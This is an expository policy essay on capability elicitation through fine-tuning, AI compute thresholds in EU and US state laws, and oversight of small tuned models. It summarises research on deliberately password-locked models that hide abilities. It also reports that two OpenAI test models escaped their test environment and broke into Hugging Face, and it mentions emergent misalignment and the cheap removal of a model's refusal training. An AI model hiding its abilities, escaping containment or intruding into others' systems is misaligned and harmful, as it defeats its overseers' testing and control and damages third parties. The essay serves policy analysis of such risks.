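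Developers test models for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release them. If a test only prompts the model, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the right prompt. Someone who later fine-tunes the model may get a much higher score. According to the testing argument, developers should therefore fine-tune the model themselves before they rely on a low score.

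In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning can bring out a model's hidden abilities. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, which had 1 billion parameters in the coding experiment. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

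On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Unlocking one ability could also unlock others, even those behind a different password. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognize a good answer, reinforcement learning still often worked if the model's initial attempts were not too poor.

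One objection is that a password lock is artificial, and a naturally hidden ability might be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues got broadly similar results with models they trained from scratch on a toy task, but those models were also deliberately locked. Their method was also less reliable with poor demonstrations. The locked model stayed below its hidden level of ability when the demonstrations came from a weaker model and many were wrong, no matter how many it was trained on. This could be a serious limitation if a model's abilities exceed those of its testers, since nobody could write good demonstrations.

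The gap can also be large in models that nobody has locked. Gemma 2 27B almost never solved the parity task until it was fine-tuned, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning raised its base model's score on competition mathematics about fivefold. These skills are harmless, but a tester who only prompted either model before this training would have badly underestimated what it could do afterward.

It could be objected that such training teaches a new ability instead of revealing an existing one, so the untuned model's low score was accurate. For a safety decision, it may not matter which is true. Let

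$$A(b) = \max_{m:\,\text{cost}(m)\le b} \text{score}(m)$$

be the best score that anyone can get by spending at most $b$ on adapting the model, where $m$ can be a prompt, a set of tools or a fine-tuning run. A test with a few prompts estimates $A$ for a very small budget. That may be enough for a model that customers can only prompt. If the developer releases the weights or sells a fine-tuning service, the relevant budget is whatever a capable attacker would spend, and it makes no difference whether the money goes to teaching or eliciting. Even then the test gives only a lower bound, because someone may find a better method later.

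OpenAI followed this reasoning before it released its open-weight gpt-oss model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks and a programming environment for the security ones. The tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have slightly extended what open-weight models could already do in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but they depend on how well its team did the training. Outsiders with better data or methods might produce a more capable model.

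Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in their tests of dangerous abilities. But written commitments don't always require it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make "concerted efforts at capability elicitation", either by fine-tuning the model or by giving it good prompts and tools. The developer could keep that promise without any fine-tuning. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75% and asked for more detail, including how much compute the developer would spend on fine-tuning. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether a low test score reflects a weak model or little effort by the developer to elicit its abilities.

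## What the pattern implies for compute thresholds

Several governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a law places duties on a model or its developer. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, this is the most common way for laws to define a frontier model.

The success of small tuned models looks like a serious problem for laws that rely on compute thresholds. A threshold protects people only if dangerous abilities take more training compute than it allows. Small tuned models stay below the threshold, yet they match much larger models on some tasks. If some of those tasks are dangerous, the laws won't cover some dangerous models.

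Small tuned models match larger ones on some tasks, but most of the evidence compares parameter counts, while legal thresholds are based on training compute. In the InstructGPT case, the model with fewer parameters also took less compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, while the 175-billion-parameter version took 3.1 × 10²³. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have covered the larger model but not the tuned smaller one, which labelers preferred. Qwen3-8B also has far fewer parameters than the larger GPT-3, but training it took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above that threshold.

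### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidance, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document it, summarize its training data and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk." The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

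Both thresholds allow exceptions. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models despite exceeding 10²⁵, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. The Act can therefore reach a model that has frontier abilities but was trained with less compute, if someone notices it. A model that is dangerous at one task and poor at everything else would be harder to designate.

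A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it only has to document its own changes and the new training data. The Commission bases its enforcement on this guidance, which is not legally binding, and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and covers only broadly trained, general models. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model appears to be exempt, because a "frontier developer" must itself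 have used, or intend to use, that much compute. The definition does not mention a teacher model's compute, so apparently only the student's own compute would count when a small model is distilled from a frontier model.

All frontier developers in California must publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, excluding models below the compute line was one of the changes lawmakers made to overcome opposition. In the law's findings, lawmakers acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

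New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the act closer to California's law.

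The table includes two older American rules that never took effect or no longer apply. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how both treat fine-tuning.

| Rule | Compute line | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | A modifier becomes a provider above one third of the original compute |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Counts toward the total |
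| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Unclear |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | Covers tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Counts toward the total |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | Covers distillation from a frontier model above $5 million |

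### Twenty minutes on one chip

None of these rules comes close to covering ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a company tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, more than three times as many as the shop used for its complaints. By the usual estimate, this takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^7 \approx 5 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

One third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², which is some 70,000 times as much. The gap can be even larger, because the one-third rule depends on the original model's compute. If the company started from Qwen3-8B, it would have to use about 1.2 million times as much compute before it became a provider.

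When training updates the whole model, the rule has a simple meaning. The number of parameters is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{tune}}}{C_{\text{pretrain}}} = \frac{6ND_{\text{tune}}}{6ND_{\text{pretrain}}} = \frac{D_{\text{tune}}}{D_{\text{pretrain}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. To exceed the one-third threshold, the company would have to train on more than 12 trillion tokens, a third of the number used to pretrain Qwen3-8B, which would amount to a second pretraining.

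A chip like those used for VibeThinker's predecessor can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it averages 40% of that, the company's tuning run takes 20 minutes. At the $2 an hour implied by that project's costs, the computing bill is 67 cents.

Even ambitious training can stay under the EU's one-third threshold. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which greatly improved its base model at competition mathematics, used roughly a fifth as much compute as pretraining, according to the research organization Epoch AI. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, that company would not have become a provider under the EU rule. InstructGPT's training used even less compute, 1.6% of the amount used for pretraining.

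The Commission sensibly wants the rule to spare the many businesses that adapt existing models, most of which, like the shop, create no new danger. But a limit high enough to spare them also spares someone who tunes a model for harm, because both use about the same amount of compute.

### Which abilities are dangerous?

Beating GPT-5.4 at identifying grammar mistakes, or giving answers that people prefer, is not evidence that a small model can help build a weapon. It helps to assess the argument against thresholds in terms of the harms that the laws are meant to prevent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve either expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without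 meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

Help with weapons requires broad scientific knowledge and skill at solving unfamiliar practical problems, the areas where small models have done worst. VibeThinker was far behind Gemini 3 Pro on graduate-level science, and specialized science models did badly on laboratory evidence. This offers only limited reassurance, because an attacker could give a small model the documents it needs. In the study of medical meta-analyses, documents let an 8-billion-parameter model without medical training match a larger medical one.

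Cyberattacks are more worrying because a program can check whether an attack worked, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward. VibeThinker came fairly close to Gemini 3 Pro on one programming test but not on a harder one, and neither test measured attacks directly. A real attack also takes many steps in a row, and small models may keep falling behind at this because the ability has no upper limit.

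Some dangerous abilities may need little compute because they are narrow. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. SB 53 has no such provision and covers only general models, so it would not cover a specialized biology model, however much compute its training used.

Overall, the claim that small tuned models already have catastrophic abilities goes well beyond the evidence from classification, extraction and preference tests. It could still become true. Suppose a certain dangerous ability now takes $C_d$ of training compute, and better algorithms divide that amount by $g$ every year. A fixed line at $T$ stops covering the ability after

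$$t = \frac{\log(C_d/T)}{\log g}$$

years. If the ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, the line is at 10²⁶ and $g$ is 3, the law has about two years. Better chips make no difference to this calculation, because they make each operation cheaper without reducing the number needed.

The best-known failure of SB 53 so far had little to do with small models, and a lower compute threshold would not have solved either of the problems it exposed. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law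 to models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds say that a threshold does not have to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. They would use it to identify models for further scrutiny, starting with notification, then tests and risk assessments. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, similarly treats a threshold as a trigger for reporting and evaluation.

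Compute works well as a first filter because it is easy to apply. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but can measure a model's abilities only afterward. Inspectors can check the amount later and compare it between companies. A compute threshold also keeps the number of models regulators must examine manageable. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and none known to be above 10²⁶. Regulators could study 20 models closely, but not every specialized model that someone fine-tunes on a rented chip.

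Such a filter can also provide early warning. If dangerous abilities usually appear first in the models with the most compute, tests on those models will reveal them before small models catch up, perhaps a few years before. Governments could use that time to strengthen defenses, for example by fixing vulnerable software. The warning is useful only if they act on it, and it won't come in time if a small fine-tuned model gains the ability first.

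Compute thresholds would still be useful if some small models were dangerous, but falling below the threshold would not be evidence that a model is safe.

### Attempts to close the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos accept thresholds but worry that developers can make models more capable without adding to the official compute count. They found that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement in a model's general performance, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore recommended that the United States count fine-tuning above 15%. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would have exceeded that limit, but InstructGPT's would not, nor would the mathematics tuning in their own comparison, which used less than 10%. They acknowledge that tuning can have a significant effect on narrow tasks. Their limit suits broad improvements but misses the specialized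 ones behind the argument against thresholds.

For models that reuse an earlier model, including distilled ones, they recommend allowing for a compute saving of up to about ten times. If a regulator applied this in full to a distilled model with Qwen3-8B's training compute, the model's count would rise from 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁵, and the EU would presume that a model small enough to run on a good laptop posed systemic risk. With the same adjustment, a distilled model with SmolLM3-3B's training compute would still count as only 2 × 10²⁴.

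They also want to account for model expansion, in which developers enlarge a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute. At the upper end, a developer could build a model that would normally take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The compute behind a distilled model is especially hard to count. The EU includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, according to Epoch AI, but that is usually a small part of what the student gains. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 800 million tokens if each has 1,000. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating them takes around 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's lowest threshold. The examples were valuable because of the teacher's pretraining, which took over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet a law that added a teacher's entire training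 to its student's count would classify the shop's complaint sorter as a frontier model if a frontier model had labeled its data. New York's $5 million minimum was a reasonable compromise, though DeepSeek's smaller students would probably have cost far less to train.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual when a model answers can replace about 99% of its training compute. The developer often doesn't control this amount, since users can run a model as many times as they like. Whoever sets a training threshold can make some allowance for this, but has to guess how much compute users will use.

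If more complete counting includes the compute used to train a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer just below the limit has a reason to do less of that training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes accounting rules that would make gaming the limit harder without discouraging developers from reducing risks.

Critics doubt that better accounting will be enough. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, objected in 2024 that many techniques greatly improve performance without adding to training FLOP. Epoch AI, in an article written with policy staff from Google DeepMind, argues that some operations improve a model more than others for the same compute. Its example is o1, a reasoning model probably built from GPT-4o. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1, with what Epoch AI guesses was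 less than 10% more compute. Using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

Such laws regulate Google DeepMind, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the article does not call for abolishing thresholds. It recommends better research on what different uses of compute achieve, more evaluation of models, and greater attention to companies and applications.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 10²⁵ line

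In October 2026, journalists obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described it as a translation of Anthropic's published policy proposals into legislative language, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The draft would again use compute as a first filter, treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the bar for blocking a model would be much higher, based on deaths, serious injuries or damage.

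David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies," but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation, Sacks said the threshold was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also said large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders can't easily check the 10²⁷ figure.

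California's higher threshold exempts more companies but leaves a gap. SB 53's main duties apply to frontier models, so a company with billions in revenue could release a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without publishing a transparency report, however capable the model was. Anthropic's lower threshold would close much of that gap but might still miss some strong models. DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs were used to train many of the best small reasoning models of its time, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including reinforcement learning.

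Sacks has a point about cost. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of a chip's top speed, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million in computing, which a well-funded startup can afford, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs about ten times as much. These costs will fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary companies, even as better algorithms let more capable models stay below it. Lowering the threshold would cover more of those models, but also more ordinary companies.

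His concern applies much less to specialist models. An 8-billion-parameter model would have to train on more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵, nearly six times as many as Qwen3-8B. Companies that tune existing models would be at risk only if the law also counted the compute somebody else had used to train them. SB 53 appears to avoid this by counting what the developer itself used, and a federal law could do the same. For small businesses, that wording matters more than whether the threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

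In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. Most of these measures need a rule for which companies they cover, so the argument over where to set the threshold will probably continue.

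### Other places to draw the line

A law could regulate companies by size instead of models by compute. California's $500 million revenue test partly does this, but it only adds duties for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. A law based entirely on revenue or research spending could cover every model a large company makes, including small ones distilled from its best systems, while sparing startups. It would miss small companies with dangerous models and anyone who downloads open weights and fine-tunes them privately.

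Capability tests address the danger most directly. An early draft of SB 1047 combined them with compute by covering any model that could be expected to match the benchmark performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This test would have kept covering equally capable models as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train them. But lawmakers removed it from the final version, and developers would have had trouble predicting before training whether it would apply. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and compute or on a system's actual risks.

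Testers also have to find an ability before regulators can act on it, so the law would need to specify how much fine-tuning testers must try. General benchmarks would be a poor way to identify a model that is good at one narrow task, since it may do badly on nearly all of them.

Limits on fine-tuning compute are the least promising of these options. SB 1047's limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was about 60 million times the compute used in the 8-billion-parameter example. (Under the version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency would have set the amount from 2027.) A limit low enough to cover harmful tuning would also cover the shop and the clinic, and nobody could enforce it on a run that takes 20 minutes.

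It is better to deal with harmful tuning before a developer releases the weights. The original developer has the money and expertise to test what tuning could bring out, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and there are far fewer such developers than people who tune models. SB 53 already treats making a frontier model available for others to modify as deployment. The compute threshold could be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

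By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. The law directs the department to favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. Those criteria favor compute over capability tests, though they do not favor any particular compute threshold.

California may also make the 10²⁶ threshold matter less. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopts them, companies below the threshold would no longer be exempt from state safety standards. The state would then have to decide what a company with a very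 small model must prove.

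## Oversight of small, specialized models

A government that wanted every company with a small model to prove the model was safe would first have to find those companies. Tuning an 8-billion-parameter model can cost less than a dollar in computing, the result fits on a laptop, and nobody has to register it. In April 2025, Alibaba said that developers had published more than 100,000 models based on its Qwen family on Hugging Face. Inspecting each for one day would take about 400 working years. Inspectors would still miss private models, such as the shop's complaint sorter, because no public site lists them.

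Hardware limits don't stop people from running capable models for long either. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 15 at 4 bits, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models such a card could run matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The delay may be longer than that, because the estimate relies on benchmarks, where small models tend to look better than they do in practical work.

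### The computing behind a fraud campaign

Most small models are harmless, so the case for overseeing them depends on what the harmful ones could do. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated how much computing power four kinds of malicious campaign would need if they used only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, who works at the research organization RAND, based each campaign on a real case.

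| Campaign | Real case | Simulated workload |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti, a company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 messages in 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images for blackmail | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |
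| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams reported in a 2023 survey | Transcribing speech, writing a reply and speaking it within 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri ran text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, an older data-center chip, and measured the operations and memory traffic for each step. Puri then totaled these for each campaign many times, using randomly chosen settings such as model size and message length. To allow for omitted steps and more efficient software, Puri widened the range tenfold at both ends. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle much of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the upper ends.

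A rough calculation supports this. The largest disinformation campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, and a 30-billion-parameter model performs about two operations per parameter for each token:

$$2 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^7 = 6 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At the speed of the 20-minute tuning run, one chip would need about 25 minutes for this. Models generate text less efficiently than they train, but even at a twentieth of that speed, the whole campaign would take about eight hours.

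Puri also compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and reported that all five took more computing than any of the campaigns, which seems too strong. By the formula above, even the smallest disinformation campaign takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, while Puri's figure for a day of transcription at a 20-person call center is at most 10¹⁴. But predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a limit on computing that stopped the campaigns would also stop that research. Puri's main conclusion, that adjusting compute limits won't solve the problem, therefore still holds.

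### What small models add to existing harms

The study measures computing, which is only part of what a campaign needs. Puri acknowledges that models of this size may not yet be good enough to carry out the campaigns. They may be good enough at persuasion, since in an experiment that Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive about politics than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. But fraud takes more than persuasion. The email simulation assumes that the attackers already control the company's email accounts, and gaining that control is probably harder than writing the messages.

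Puri also did not measure how much harm small models add to what criminals could already do. Thieves robbed Ubiquiti in 2015, before language models could write a convincing email, and the Brexit accounts didn't need a language model either. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 emails from a template and one in a thousand succeeds. A model that doubles the success rate would add ten victims, but one that only saves the gang an afternoon of writing may add almost none, because writing time wasn't limiting the gang.

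Criminals can misuse commercial models too, so the comparison should also include them. A small model on a private computer adds secrecy. OpenAI has closed the accounts of attackers who used its models, but no company can do that to someone who runs downloaded weights at home. It is hard to tell from crime statistics how much this matters. Puri cites the FBI's figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, but reports of such crimes seldom identify any model used.

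### Biological design models

The threat study is about crimes that general models can assist, but in biology the worry is about specialized models. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict what biological molecules do and to design new ones. Many took far less compute to train than a leading chatbot, which is why Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for them. They are the hardest case for anyone who wants to exempt small models, because a model could contribute to catastrophic harm while being useless at everything else.

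Public evidence about the danger is limited. Turning a design into a weapon takes skill, materials and, as Puri points out, a laboratory. Few published studies measure how much these models would help someone who lacked those things, and researchers have good reason not to publish the details. The benefits are better documented, since the same models help scientists develop drugs and vaccines. But defense is slower here than against fraud. A bank can block a new scam within days, while making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

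Epoch AI reported in early 2025 that only about 3% of some 370 biological models had any safeguards. Evo 2, an open genome model from that year, was one of them. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This makes misuse harder, but someone with the missing data could try training the model on it.

Governments could also restrict access to the most sensitive data, ask developers to vet the users of the most capable models, or require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Screening by DNA companies doesn't depend on knowing which model, if any, produced a design. But it has gaps where it is voluntary, and the screening software has to keep up with new designs.

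### Developers, tuning services and hosting sites

The company that trains the original model can influence every model later tuned from it. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it is the best example so far, because the result applied to every version that others might later tune. But a developer can't rely on safeguards built into open weights. Zhipu, a Chinese company, released an open-weight model that refused about 95% of harmful requests. Testers cut that to between 3 and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The United States also has little legal power over Zhipu, so it can't make the company test its models before release.

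Companies that sell fine-tuning can also check for misuse. OpenAI has screened customers' training data for unsafe content since 2023. This covers all outside tuning of its closed models, since customers can't get the weights and tune them elsewhere. But dangerous training data can look ordinary. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model began giving misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Testing the tuned model on unrelated questions, as well as screening the data, would have given the service a better chance of noticing. A customer who fails the screening can still rent a chip and tune an open-weight model.

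Hosting sites can remove a harmful model, but copies can continue to circulate. The DeepNude app appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2019, and people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. After the original went offline, copies appeared on several other sites. Removal probably deters casual users, but it doesn't stop people who already have a copy. Sites could also require uploaders to name the model they started from, which would make derivatives easier to trace, but neither measure applies to models that their owners never upload.

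### What the House learned about Chinese models

The firm that deploys a model knows the most about what it does, so oversight often starts with asking firms which models they use. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It found that these models are widespread in the economy and that much of their use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year.

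The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on computing for each. It said replacing one could take six months, though it could switch most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

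Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so nobody could have discovered their use of the models from sales records. The committees needed seven months, with document requests and briefings, to establish what three cooperating companies were running. A regulator could not repeat that process for every business that tunes a model.

The committees therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' other recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Trump administration was considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

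Few have replied directly to the report, and none of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Shortly before the report came out, Airbnb responded to the disclosure plan in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb said that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. (The rule checker described earlier runs on Google's Gemma.) China's embassy objected to politicizing trade and technology. In early August, just after the committees wrote to DoorDash, Chinese industry experts called the inquiry political and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026).

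The report's concerns about national dependence have little to do with model size, and some of the models it discusses are large. Its security concerns are more relevant here. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but the weights themselves could still carry unwanted behavior. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

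A list of ingredients would give a buyer reason to check for such behavior but would not show whether the model has it. The list for Thomson Reuters' retrained model would include "Qwen" whether the retraining had removed a flaw, left it in place or added a new one. An American base model could also have hidden flaws, so the buyer would still have to test the finished product.

### Regulating the use

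The EU's AI Act also regulates AI systems by purpose, and these rules apply regardless of model size. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place are generally "high-risk." Their providers must manage risks, document the system, keep records of its operation, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy. A program like the one at St George's would count as high-risk today, although it was far simpler than any language model.

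*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a company takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it substantially modifies someone else's system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. If the shop turned its complaint sorter into a tool for ranking job applicants, it would have those duties even if the tuning run took only 20 minutes. The same run would not count under the Act's one-third rule for general-purpose models.

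These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans added in 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

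One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that the new bans include one on "nudifier" apps. DeepNude's successors are now illegal in the EU, however little computing they use. Banning a use avoids having to measure the model, but someone still has to find the people behind an anonymous app.

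Tuned models in medical devices raise a further problem, because each retraining changes the model. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that AI-enabled devices will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the EU's existing device rules. If every retraining required a new assessment, manufacturers would have a reason to leave outdated models in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its application for a medical device. The plan says what the manufacturer may change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. Updates that follow an approved plan need no new application. The EU AI Act likewise requires no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in its first one. Under such a plan, a company that sells a scan-reading model could retrain it on new scans every few months, provided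 each new version passed the agreed tests. Switching to a different base model would probably fall outside the plan.

This approach depends on the manufacturer's tests catching any loss of accuracy on unusual patients, where tuned models often fail. It also covers only products with a medical purpose. A model that a clinic uses to write appointment letters is not a medical device, even if it leaves out a warning that a patient needed.

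### The case against more rules

Cost is the main objection. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the European Commission estimates that complying with some of the high-risk rules costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The shop spent $25,000 on its entire tuning project. If it had to pay the lower figure for its complaint sorter, it would need roughly 13 million calls to break even instead of 6.6 million. It might go back to prompting a large model, which would cost more to run and would not necessarily be safer. A rule that covered every tuned model would therefore help the companies that sell access to large ones.

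Complaint sorting isn't a high-risk use, so the shop wouldn't have to pay this. But some lawyers think the Act overregulates even high-risk systems. Raposo (2026) argues this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, and adds that the changes of 2026 mostly bought time. The changes did give smaller organizations some relief by simplifying their duties, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

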